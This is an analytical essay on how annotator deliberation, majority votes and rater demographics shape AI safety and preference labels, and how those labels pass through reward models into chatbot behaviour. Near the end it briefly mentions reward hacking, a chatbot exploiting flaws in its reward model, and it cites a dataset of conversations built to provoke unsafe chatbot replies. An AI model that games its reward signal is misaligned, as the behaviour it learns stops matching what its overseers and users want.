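A harm scale with a top and a bottom is more like the jurors' punishment scale than an open-ended dollar award. If annotators behave like the Phoenix juries, discussion will raise the ratings of responses they privately scored slightly above the middle and lower the ratings of those they scored slightly below it. The finished dataset would have fewer ratings in the middle, and borderline responses would look more clear-cut than the annotators had found them. This is an inference from juries, and there are good reasons to expect the effect to be weaker in annotation, or even reversed.

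The juries still used the middle of their scale. Their most common rating was 4, the midpoint, which 90 of them chose. Only 32 chose 7 or 8. Ratings bunched more at the bottom, where 63 juries chose 0 and just 16 chose 1.

Polarization also depends on the mix of opinions a group starts with. Groups drawn equally from two opposite sides tend to move toward the middle. In *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* (Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay‐Tsoory, 2025), 47 groups of four rated ten moral dilemmas from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 8 (completely appropriate). Participants rated each dilemma privately, discussed it for up to 140 seconds to agree on a rating, then rated it privately again. Private ratings became more extreme after discussions in which all four had started on the same side of the scale than after those in which they had not, but more than three quarters of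 the discussions began with people on both sides.

When labeling projects discuss only disputed items, annotators may never discuss the responses most likely to push a group toward an extreme rating, which are those everyone already considers fairly harmful. A dispute between a 2 and a 6 on a scale of 0 to 8 will probably end near the middle. A shift toward the extreme is more likely when one annotator says 5 and another says 7, because both already lean toward "harmful".

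Grant review panels resemble annotation more than juries do, since their members score many items on a bounded scale. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, discussion generally brings the assigned reviewers' scores closer together, and some studies estimate that it changes whether a proposal gets funded in only 10–13% of cases. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

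It also isn't clear that people shift more when the harm is more serious. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), the severity of a dilemma had little relation to how often people strengthened or weakened their judgments of it. That result is tentative because each dilemma had only 6 to 10 responses per condition.

### Toxicity ratings

Some toxicity projects have had annotators discuss their ratings, but the aim was to produce labels, not to test for polarization. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), two annotators rated 300 sentences from reviews of scientific papers, discussed their disagreements and could then change their ratings. Their kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.92, so they converged, but kappa doesn't measure the direction in which ratings moved. During their discussions, the annotators also agreed on a rule that a strong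 word is assertive and not toxic if deleting it would weaken the criticism and it isn't on a list of emotive types. This rule can only push the rating of a disputed sentence toward "not toxic", whichever way the annotators leaned at first. The effect of such a rule on the final ratings could easily be mistaken for polarization.

The design of the scale can also make ratings look more extreme after discussion. On the four-point toxicity scale described at the start of this section, the point between "toxic" and "not toxic" is "unsure", which records doubt rather than moderate harm. Any discussion that resolves the doubt will move ratings out of that category, even if nobody's view of how bad the comment is becomes more extreme.

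Discussion doesn't always remove doubt, and annotators can record what remains if the labeling form has an option for it. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators labeled speech recordings and at first agreed unanimously about toxicity on only 66% of them. The project sent 7% of the samples to a discussion stage. After review, 40 samples were labeled "Cannot say" and another 8 had no consensus. One difficult recording contained a word that could have been a slur or a reclaimed term, depending on who was speaking, and the instructions told annotators not to guess the speaker's identity. Further discussion could not have established who was speaking, and without a "Cannot say" option the recording would have been labeled as a clear case.

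## Which people are outvoted on safety and preference labels?

Any vote that isn't unanimous leaves somebody outvoted, whether or not the annotators then discuss the item. The outvoted people may belong to a demographic minority, or they may have only their answer in common. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators belong to an ethnic minority, and 12 of those 20 mark a certain response harmful, as do 32 of the other 80. "Harmful" loses by 44 votes to 56. Members of the ethnic minority are outvoted at a higher rate than the other annotators (60% against 40%), but 32 of the 44 outvoted annotators are from outside that minority.

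Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) showed early on, in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, that majority labels represent some annotators better than others. They used kappa to measure each annotator's agreement with the majority label on eight tasks. When annotators judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative also had very low agreement with the majority.

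Some of these people may have been careless, so the researchers also compared social groups, using the positive-or-negative labels. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, while kappa did not differ significantly by gender or politics. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 0.26. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random White annotator would match the majority better than a random Black annotator about 55% of the time. The evidence for the gap may also be weaker than reported, because the published significance test implies about 2,390 annotators, far more than the dataset has.

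### Chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety labels for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Unlike HateXplain, it also includes demographic information about the raters. In one part of the dataset, 104 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. There were 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

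In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. A majority vote would therefore outvote most White raters, along with the seven Black raters who didn't call it unsafe.

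Few projects can afford 104 raters, and a small panel's result depends heavily on who is on it. At these rates, a majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would choose "unsafe" 78% of the time, compared with 30% for three randomly chosen White raters.

Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and the gap is not typical. They also modeled the ratings of 252 people on 1,340 conversations, accounting for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse. Race alone and gender alone made no clear difference, but the combination did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to choose something other than "safe", while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to choose "unsafe". Treating all Asian women as one group could hide both tendencies, because they point in opposite directions.

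The sample had only 24 East Asian raters of any gender, so a few unusually lenient women could account for much of the result. Letting the model combine race with other traits also added little overall. Its general predictors, which included the phase of data collection, explained 29.7% of the variation, up from 28.1%.

The researchers had first removed raters they considered unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing with others unusually often, though the researchers also checked suspicious raters by hand. Among the raters of the 350 conversations, they removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White, 5 of 26 Asian, 3 of 16 multiracial and no Latino raters. Because the removals were spread fairly evenly, the filter probably didn't create the racial differences, but it may have removed people with unusual views from several groups.

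Trust and safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% (about 105 conversations), while the reverse happened on 4% (about 14). So the experts agreed with people outvoted for finding a conversation unsafe much more often than with people outvoted for finding one safe. Their agreement matters more if the label is meant to apply company policy than if it is meant to record public opinion, because these experts write the guidelines.

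### Generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to images with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each of 1,000 generated images was shown with its prompt and received about 32 ratings on a five-point scale of harm. The team favored images on which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed, so disagreement was probably higher than it would be on ordinary images.

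Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the chance that a member of the first group rates an image as more harmful than a member of the second group does, so 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Gen Z (18–27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

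The gender and racial gaps shrank when people judged harm to others. The wording of a question can therefore affect who is in the minority, even when the raters and images stay the same.

Combining race and age again revealed more than either trait alone. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with other raters. The ratio was 1.04 for Gen Z and 1.12 for Black raters. It was about 1.4 for Black raters in Gen Z and 1.3 for Black millennials, but only 1.06, and not statistically significant, for Black raters in Gen X. A project that recruited older Black raters to represent Black opinion could therefore miss the views of Black Gen Z raters, which stood out most.

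The researchers tested whether such differences would change final labels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then comparing the averages. They counted an image only if the two panels gave different verdicts in at least half of the draws. By this test, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 images for bias that everyone else would pass, or 5–6% of the 450 images in that category. White raters would pass 17 that everyone else would flag. In each category of harm, women would flag 9 to 14 images that men would pass. These counts leave out less consistent reversals, so any single round of voting would produce more.

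A more diverse panel can make labels stricter for some images and more lenient for others. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that diverse raters flagged images reflecting social bias that experts had passed, while the experts flagged some violent images that the diverse raters considered safe.

### Disagreement within a community

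Some projects try to protect minority views by asking members of the affected community to label the data. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this idea on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use for themselves. The 21 annotators were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women, and each worked on a slur aimed at their own community. For each of 100 posts per slur, they said whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and whether it should if the author did not.

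Members of the same community often disagreed. When they assumed the author belonged to their community, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs, not far above chance. When they assumed the author was an outsider, it was about 0.25 for the slurs against LGBTQIA+ people and women, and −0.06 for the n-word. The negative figure may be misleading, because alpha can fall to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and annotators seem to have wanted most n-word posts reported if an outsider had written them.

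Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why people who shared an identity still chose different labels. One trans person did not reclaim the slur against gay men, seeing it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. A panel recruited simply as "LGBTQIA+ annotators" could outvote that person, and the label would still appear to have the community's approval.

No outsiders labeled the posts, so the study can't show how they would have voted. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity. For the n-word, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who wanted a post reported was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author, but only 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. The tool also gave a high score to a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is also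 a slur. Someone who knows the slang would be right to call that post harmless, even if a majority who didn't know it disagreed.

The study recruited annotators through professional groups for AI researchers, gave them no training and showed them posts without their original context. These conditions may have lowered agreement. A sample of 21 also can't establish what any of the three communities thinks.

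### How well do traits and values predict a label?

Knowing a person's demographic group helps little in predicting how they will label an item. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that no single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation among raters of the same DICES conversation. The highest figure in two other datasets was 6.2%. Across all three datasets, two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

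Such a small share of variation can still matter to a vote. Take two groups of equal size that flag an item at rates *a* and *b*, with an average of 50%. Group membership then explains

(a − b)²

of the variation. If it explains 1.7%, the gap between the groups is about 13 points, for example 56.5% and 43.5%. A majority of one group would flag the item and a majority of the other would pass it, even though knowing someone's group would barely improve a guess about that person's label.

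Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave language models the annotators' demographic details. The models' accuracy on individual labels hardly changed (58.7% without the details and at most 58.9% with them, where guessing scores 50%), but they estimated the split across the whole pool considerably better. Some of that improvement may not come from predicting the groups' views more accurately. Without demographic details, a model tends to predict the same answer for every annotator, so almost any variation in its predictions would bring them closer to a real split.

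Shared values might explain more of the disagreement over labels than demographic traits do. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) measured how much disagreement disappears when labels are sorted into groups. On DICES, sorting by gender removed 2% of the disagreement, adding ethnicity raised that to 21%, and adding age, location and education raised it to 51%. On ValuePrism, a dataset of moral judgments, sorting by the value behind each judgment removed between 85% and 99%.

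Comparing demographics with values this way is unfair because the datasets differ and the measure favors small groups. A group with one member can't disagree with itself. On DIVE, gender, ethnicity and age together removed 92% of the disagreement, but they create 30 combinations for about 32 ratings per image, so most groups would have only one or two members. ValuePrism has about seven judgments per situation to divide among as many as ten values. It also assigns values to judgments rather than people. One judgment about putting down an injured animal may be based on a right to life and another on a right not to suffer, which explains the disagreement but doesn't show that anyone's values could have predicted it.

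Parappan and Henao also tested predictions on DICES. A model that knew the annotators' demographic groups scored 0.74, compared with 0.68 for one given the same number of random groups (0.5 is guessing). But five traits combined can nearly identify a rater, and the test probably included raters whose other labels the model had already seen, so it may have learned individual habits. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points to a similar gap in earlier studies, which found that demographics improved predictions but didn't check whether knowing which annotator gave each label would improve them as much.

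*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of values and demographics as predictors of a person's ratings. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values they seemed to reflect. A second model used the description to predict that person's other ratings. These descriptions were more informative than demographics in four of five datasets, including DICES, though two of the four were small and gave noisy results. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation already predicted answers well. Sorting DICES raters into two groups by these descriptions kept 60% of the useful information in their past ratings.

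However, the descriptions came from people's ratings, so they may capture rating habits as well as values. If someone marks almost everything unsafe, the model could describe them as deeply concerned about harm. It would then correctly predict more of their "unsafe" labels, even if they had some other reason for choosing them. Asking people about their values before they label anything would be a better test.

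### Preferences with more than one winner

There is much less evidence about who is outvoted on preference labels. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more people, so keeping only one winner would discard a response that most of the panel had accepted. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

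Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, which is enough to produce the 79% without any cultural division. If each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of approval, about 72% of responses would have won a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives. On a question about using Malay in private companies, all three people accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer about the language's place in national identity.

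Chua and colleagues also argue that picking a single winner distorts which responses seem popular. The first-listed response won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although the second received the most approvals overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place. This pattern would be expected if ties went to whichever response was listed first, so the distortion may come largely from the tie-breaking rule.

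An acceptable response can still be the worse of two, so choosing a winner is not an error in itself. But the label on the losing response doesn't show that most people found it acceptable.

The sample is too small to show which Malaysians are outvoted. The researchers recruited people from several ethnic groups but assigned prompts at random, so three people from the peninsula might have judged a question about Sabah. People from Sabah would then have had no vote on that prompt, but they wouldn't be counted as outvoted.

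## Whose objections are discounted once a group starts talking?

In a discussion, an annotator may persuade colleagues who would have outvoted her, but only if she states her objection and they engage with it. Experiments on mock juries and other small groups suggest that both depend partly on who she is.

### Who speaks on a mock jury

For *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025) commissioned transcripts of discussions by 407 of the Phoenix juries that Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had used to study punitive damages. Jurors had recorded a preferred punishment before talking, so the researchers could count how often jurors mentioned their own preference and how often others mentioned it. Jurors of color had wanted punishments about $2 million higher on average.

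The recordings didn't identify the speakers, so research assistants matched voices to questionnaires using gender, names and stated preferences. Most of the comparisons between individuals cover 767 jurors from the 147 juries in which the assistants could attribute at least 80% of the words.

White jurors spoke 141 more words than jurors of color (roughly 310 versus 170). They also spoke earlier, and their last remark came about four turns closer to the end, when the jury was settling its verdict. Juries chose 18% of white jurors and 7% of jurors of color as foreperson. The table shows other gaps as approximate percentages, converted from the paper's logarithmic models.

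| Measure | White jurors' advantage | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words spoken | 83% | Yes |
| Times the juror mentioned anyone's preferred punishment | 40% | Yes |
| Times the juror mentioned his or her own | 20% | Yes |
| Times anyone on the jury mentioned the juror's | 15% | Yes |
| Times the other jurors mentioned it | 1% | No |
| Times the foreperson mentioned it | 6% | No |

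White jurors' preferences came up more often mainly because white jurors mentioned their own. They may have done so because they talked more about punishments in general. Once the model accounted for that, the gap in mentioning one's own preference fell to about 12% and was no longer significant.

Differences in what jurors wanted did not explain the gap in speech, and adjusting for education and income gave similar results. The experiment assigned people to juries at random but couldn't assign their race, so some other difference between the jurors may contribute to the gap. The sample was 86% white, so the researchers had to pool Hispanic, Black and other jurors of color. The discussions took place between 1999 and 2001.

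### Dissenters of color

When a labeling project discusses only disputed items, its results depend on how the group treats people who disagree. When jurors' preferences were close to their jury's median, others mentioned the preferences of jurors of color about as often as those of white jurors. When jurors' preferences were far from the median, others mentioned those of jurors of color less often but still discussed those of white jurors a lot. Elder and colleagues had predicted a racial gap among dissenters before they saw the data, but they had not specified this exact analysis.

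The count of mentions includes rebuttals, so being mentioned doesn't necessarily mean being taken seriously. But *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in the verdicts of the Phoenix juries. According to Elder and colleagues' summary, dissenting jurors of color moved the verdict far less than white jurors with comparable dissenting views.

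Adding a second person of color to a jury did not detectably narrow the gap in speech, but the estimate is so imprecise that a second member could have closed most of the gap or made it much wider. Only ten of the 407 juries had three or more members of color, too few to show what happens when white jurors are outnumbered.

The jurors' word choices suggest what the quieter ones might have added. Jurors of color used more words about harm and fairness, while white jurors used more legal terms from the case materials. "Suffer", for example, ranked in the 42nd percentile of words used by jurors of color and the 19th percentile for white jurors. The two groups raised much the same topics but differed in emphasis. In a dispute over a harm rating, though, the emphasis on suffering would often be the argument for a higher score.

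If annotators of color are similarly discounted, the labels could become more lenient or harsher, depending on the group the content is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. If a project wanted the community's judgment, discounting it would make the labels too mild for content about Asian people and too harsh for content about Black people.

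### The number of women and the decision rule

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether women get a more equal hearing when a group includes more of them. They assigned students and other local people to groups of five containing zero to five women. A dice roll determined whether each group decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Members then discussed the "most just" way to redistribute money they would earn from a task later in the session.

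Women generally spoke less than men and were seen as less influential. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority rule.

The researchers reason that a majority can win without listening to anyone else, so numbers matter most under majority rule. When a group must be unanimous, it has a reason to draw in whoever is outnumbered. This helps both women and men when they are few, so adding women to a group that must be unanimous doesn't make it more equal.

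In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that interruptions may be one way women lose influence. Women who were outnumbered under majority rule received more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and both they and others then saw them as less influential. Women received more supportive interruptions than hostile ones when decisions had to be unanimous or when women were numerous.

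These results depend on fairly few groups. A later count gives 470 participants, or about eight groups for each combination of gender mix and decision rule. Requiring unanimity doesn't always make discussion equal, since white jurors still did more of the talking in the Phoenix juries, which had to be unanimous. The requirement may have narrowed the racial gap, but we can't tell from these juries because none of them could decide by majority.

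Many labeling protocols are hard to place in this scheme. Annotators are asked to agree, which resembles a unanimity rule, but they may know that a vote or a senior colleague will settle the item if they don't. If a vote will follow, the majority has less reason to ask a dissenter to explain their objection.

### Anger

How someone objects can matter as much as how often they object. In *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence* (2016), published in the magazine The Jury Expert, Jessica Salerno, Liana Peter-Hagene and Justin Sanchez describe an experiment in which students read evidence from the real trial of a man accused of killing his wife, then joined what they thought was an online chat with five other jurors. All five were a computer script. Four always agreed with the student, and one, with the username JasonS or AliciaS, always disagreed.

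The dissenter made the same arguments under either name. Starting in the second of seven rounds, some students saw these arguments with angry phrases added ("Seriously, this just makes me angry"), some with fearful phrases, and others with no emotional phrases. After each round, students rated their confidence in their own verdict.

Students became less sure of their verdict when JasonS was angry, even though four other jurors agreed with them, and more sure when AliciaS was angry. They rated the angry man as more credible and the angry woman as more emotional, and these impressions statistically accounted for the opposite effects. Female and male students reacted the same way.

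The gender gap appeared only when the dissenter was angry. Neither JasonS nor AliciaS changed anyone's confidence by arguing calmly or fearfully, as one would expect of a lone dissenter facing five people. The experiment measured confidence, not verdicts, so it doesn't show that an angry man would have changed the verdict.

A follow-up by Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay (2019), *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger*, added race as a factor. Anger reduced the influence of women and Black dissenters but not that of men or white dissenters. This supports the penalty for anger more than the idea that anger helps men.

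Labeling projects can hide names, as Schaekermann and colleagues did by giving workers pseudonyms. That should prevent usernames from triggering these reactions, but it works less well when an annotator's identity is part of her evidence. If she knows a word is an insult because people use it against her community, she has to reveal that she belongs to that community or leave out how she knows. She may also be angrier about the word than colleagues who have never been called it.

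### What mixed juries talk about

A group can benefit from diversity even if it hears some members less than others. In 2006, the psychologist Samuel Sommers compared all-white mock juries with juries of four white and two Black members in the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. White jurors on mixed juries cited more facts and made fewer errors than those on all-white juries, so the Black jurors' own contributions don't fully explain the difference.

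White jurors on mixed juries were also more lenient toward the defendant before the discussion began. Just knowing who else was on the jury apparently changed how they considered the case. Annotators who label items alone, without knowing whom they will later talk to, would probably miss this part of the benefit.

Elder and colleagues point out that Sommers did not measure how much Black jurors spoke or whether others took up their views, so his results don't conflict with theirs. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Hakstian and colleagues, modeled on Sommers's, that reached somewhat different conclusions about how widely and accurately mixed juries discussed the facts.

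Other jury researchers doubt that demographics matter much. The appendix to the 2023 analysis of the Phoenix verdicts quotes one review that found "weak and inconsistent effects" and another that said people often dramatically overestimate the impact of jurors' race and other traits. But these reviews mostly concern what juries decide, and one juror could barely speak without that changing the verdict.

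### The senators' field experiment

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that discussion can benefit people equally. The researchers recruited constituents of US senators Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, with the senators' cooperation, to consider immigration reform. Of the 402 people whose answers they analyzed, 198 joined moderated text discussions in 39 groups, 102 worked through the same videos and policy choices alone, and 102 had access to the material but could skip it.

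Participants then answered 41 questions about their satisfaction with the session, whether they had changed their minds, what they had learned, how they felt about immigration and how much they trusted government. Discussion raised scores by 5.8 points out of 100, and deliberating alone raised them by 3.3, compared with the people who could skip the material.

Discussion beat deliberating alone by 4 points for nonwhite participants and 2 for white participants, and by 3 points for people without a college degree and 2 for graduates. In groups that were half women, men and women each gained about 2 points. If talking in public were a worse experience for people with less status, some of these differences should have gone the other way.

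The researchers warn that their sample was large enough to detect only very large differences between groups. In their model, a lone woman in a group of five gained 1 point from discussion and the four men gained 4, a pattern that resembles the earlier work on gender. But a lone man also gained only 1 point, and all these figures are uncertain. Another 32 people, about 14% of those who took part in a discussion, never finished the survey. If they left because others had ignored them, the results would look too favorable.

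Even a much larger version of this experiment would not contradict the Phoenix findings, because Minozzi and colleagues asked what participants got out of a discussion, while Elder and colleagues counted who spoke and whose preferences other people discussed. Someone can enjoy a discussion and learn from it without influencing anyone else. The constituents also didn't have to reach a joint decision, so nobody had to give way. Training sessions for annotators may resemble the senators' experiment, but a meeting to settle a label is more like a jury's deliberation.

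### Guessing what the requester wants

In paid annotation, the requester who commissions the labels may have the most influence without ever joining the discussion. Munir and colleagues describe a habit they call performative alignment, in which workers who fear losing their pay set aside their own judgment and guess "what the requester wants". They report that this is a particular problem in poorer countries, and that paying for speed encourages safe, generic answers.

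Discussion can't recover annotators' own judgments if they have already replaced them with what they expect the client to think. Suppose three annotators each think a response is harmful to their community, but mark it harmless because they expect an American client to see it that way. Their labels agree, so if the project has annotators discuss only disputed items, they will never discuss this one.

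It's hard to tell how often workers misreport their views, because Munir and colleagues assembled their account from many separate studies and give no estimate. Some of the research they cite is about other kinds of work, including a look at women in ride-hailing and delivery who put up with harassment to protect their ratings. Guessing the requester's view is part of the job in what Coyne calls extension, but it distorts the results when a project claims to collect workers' own opinions.

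Employers can also affect what workers are willing to write to each other. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's AI products, introduced a policy on "social spaces" after a rater circulated a union survey about pay and conditions, according to Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025). Outlook Business's *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that workers later alleged the company had banned internal social channels and fired organizers. These disputes were about pay, not labels, but raters who believe a message could get them fired may be careful about challenging a guideline in a chat their employer can read.

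### Whose knowledge counts as expertise

Projects also decide in advance whose objections will count, through their choice of experts. Munir and colleagues found that research teams tend to recognize formal qualifications and overlook knowledge from experience, such as a disabled person's sense of when a remark is demeaning. The paper cites a study in which people from a region flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders considered them representative.

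Credentials can be a poor guide to who is right, even on a factual question. Research cited in the review found that academic and clinical experts often overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts, a question those readers could have settled themselves. The review also cites evidence that volunteers with direct experience of a subject label it more accurately than paid crowdworkers. But the volunteers differed in motivation as well as knowledge, so experience may not fully explain their greater accuracy.

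People may judge arguments differently once they know who the experts are. The appendix by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues cites a 1981 study in which people were more likely to credit the quality of an argument when the speaker had a high-status occupation. In another study, jurors, especially lower-class ones, saw upper-class members as more influential. Annotators could likewise give more credit to a senior adjudicator's reasons, though neither study involved annotators.

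### Deliberation as a remedy

Munir and colleagues recommend deliberation as an alternative to majority votes, which they say silence minorities. They reviewed papers from seven computing conferences and no journals, so their review includes none of the experiments on race, gender and anger described above. It also cites a finding that changing the composition of a "jury" altered 14% of toxicity classifications. The jurors were simulated from annotators' past labels and never talked to one another, so this is evidence that the result of a vote depends on who votes, but it doesn't show whose objections are discounted in a discussion.

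People who have less influence in a discussion may still fare better than they would in a vote. Suppose a quarter of a large pool are annotators of color, all of them would call a certain kind of response harmful, and nobody else would. (Real groups never divide this neatly.) In 1,000 randomly drawn groups of three, a majority vote would produce about 156 "harmful" labels. If every lone dissenter had a 10% chance of winning the others over in discussion, the number would rise to 184. If lone dissenters of color won only 5% of the time and lone white dissenters still won 10%, the number would be 163.

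With these invented rates, unequal influence removes three quarters of the benefit of talking. If dissenters of color won about 3% of the time, the benefit would disappear, and below that rate they would do better under the vote. A project would have to measure the actual rates in its own groups to know whether deliberation is a remedy.

Some of the review's other proposals address the imbalance more directly. With hourly pay, annotators would lose less money by continuing to argue, and a right to refuse work without a lower rating would reduce the fear behind performative alignment. The review also proposes giving experts from the affected community a final veto over labels produced by AI. They could use it without persuading anyone, but the project would have to decide who speaks for a community whose members may disagree.

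Nobody appears to have measured these effects in discussions of safety labels. The published accounts of the experts who met to discuss posts about the Tigray war do not compare how often each person's objections changed a label. Schaekermann and colleagues kept transcripts, but their crowd workers were not judging safety. A safety project could run the Phoenix analysis more easily than the jury researchers did, because a text chat already records who wrote each message.

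## What does a reward model or an AI judge learn from consensus labels?

Developers usually train the reward model on only the final label, whichever annotator wins the argument. The argument's effect on the finished chatbot depends on how the reward model turns labels into scores.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Response A says physical discipline is not acceptable, and response B lists some methods. Suppose 70% of a large pool of annotators prefer A.

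### From votes to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B.

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. For each labeled pair, the training loss is

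loss = −ln P(chosen response beats rejected response).

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen response a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave that response only 10%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss. If 70% of the labels on pairs like this one favor A, the average loss is smallest when the model gives A a 70% chance. A higher chance would raise the loss on the 30% of labels that favor B by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. The gap between the two scores that gives A a 70% chance is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

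A developer gets this result by training on every annotator's vote, or by collecting one vote on each of many similar pairs. The labels together still show how annotators were split, even though each label records only one winner.

A majority of three annotators would choose A on 78.4% of such pairs, and a majority of five on 83.7%, by the same arithmetic as for jury verdicts. The gaps become 1.29 and 1.64. If groups of three discuss each pair and a lone dissenter wins the others over 10% of the time, the groups would choose A on 75.9% of pairs, and the gap would be 1.15.

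Discussion widens the gap less than voting does in this example because some dissenters win. If lone supporters of B won 25% of the time and lone supporters of A only 5%, the gap would be 0.77, smaller than the gap from individual votes. If those rates were reversed, the gap would be 1.44.

### From scores to a chatbot's answers

The developer next trains the chatbot to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

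e^(gap / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table uses a β of 0.5 and a chatbot that was equally likely to write A or B before training.

| Source of each label | Labels favoring A | Score gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Chance of A after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual votes | 70% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 84% |
| Discussion among three, lone dissenter wins 10% | 75.9% | 1.15 | 9.9 | 91% |
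| Majority of three | 78.4% | 1.29 | 13.2 | 93% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 1.64 | 26.3 | 96% |

Even when the developer trains on individual votes, the trained chatbot favors A more heavily than the annotators did. It would match their 70–30 split only at a β of 1. At a β of 0.1, individual votes would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by nearly 4,800, and the chatbot would almost never write B whichever labels the developer used.

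### What the calculation leaves out

A developer might undo much of the widening without knowing about it. For splits between 55–45 and 90–10, majority votes in groups of three multiply every gap by 1.5 to 1.6. Raising the penalty β from 0.5 to about 0.75 would roughly cancel that, and developers may tune β anyway by looking at the chatbot's answers. Changing β won't work if a dataset mixes single votes with labels from larger groups, because the same split of opinion then produces different gaps in different parts of the data. It also won't work if dissenters tend to win discussions on some topics and lose them on others.

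The example also treats the two scores for the pet question as separate from the rest of the training data. A real reward model scores new responses using patterns from its whole training set, so A's score depends partly on labels for other refusals and for answers of other lengths. The chatbot isn't limited to A and B either, and it may learn to give a response that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model, a problem called reward hacking.

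Another simplification is to assume that one number per response can represent what people want. Lambert traces the case for a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which assumes that preferences are consistent. He argues that preference labels essentially fail to meet the theorem's conditions, because people's preferences change during labeling and can even be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences.

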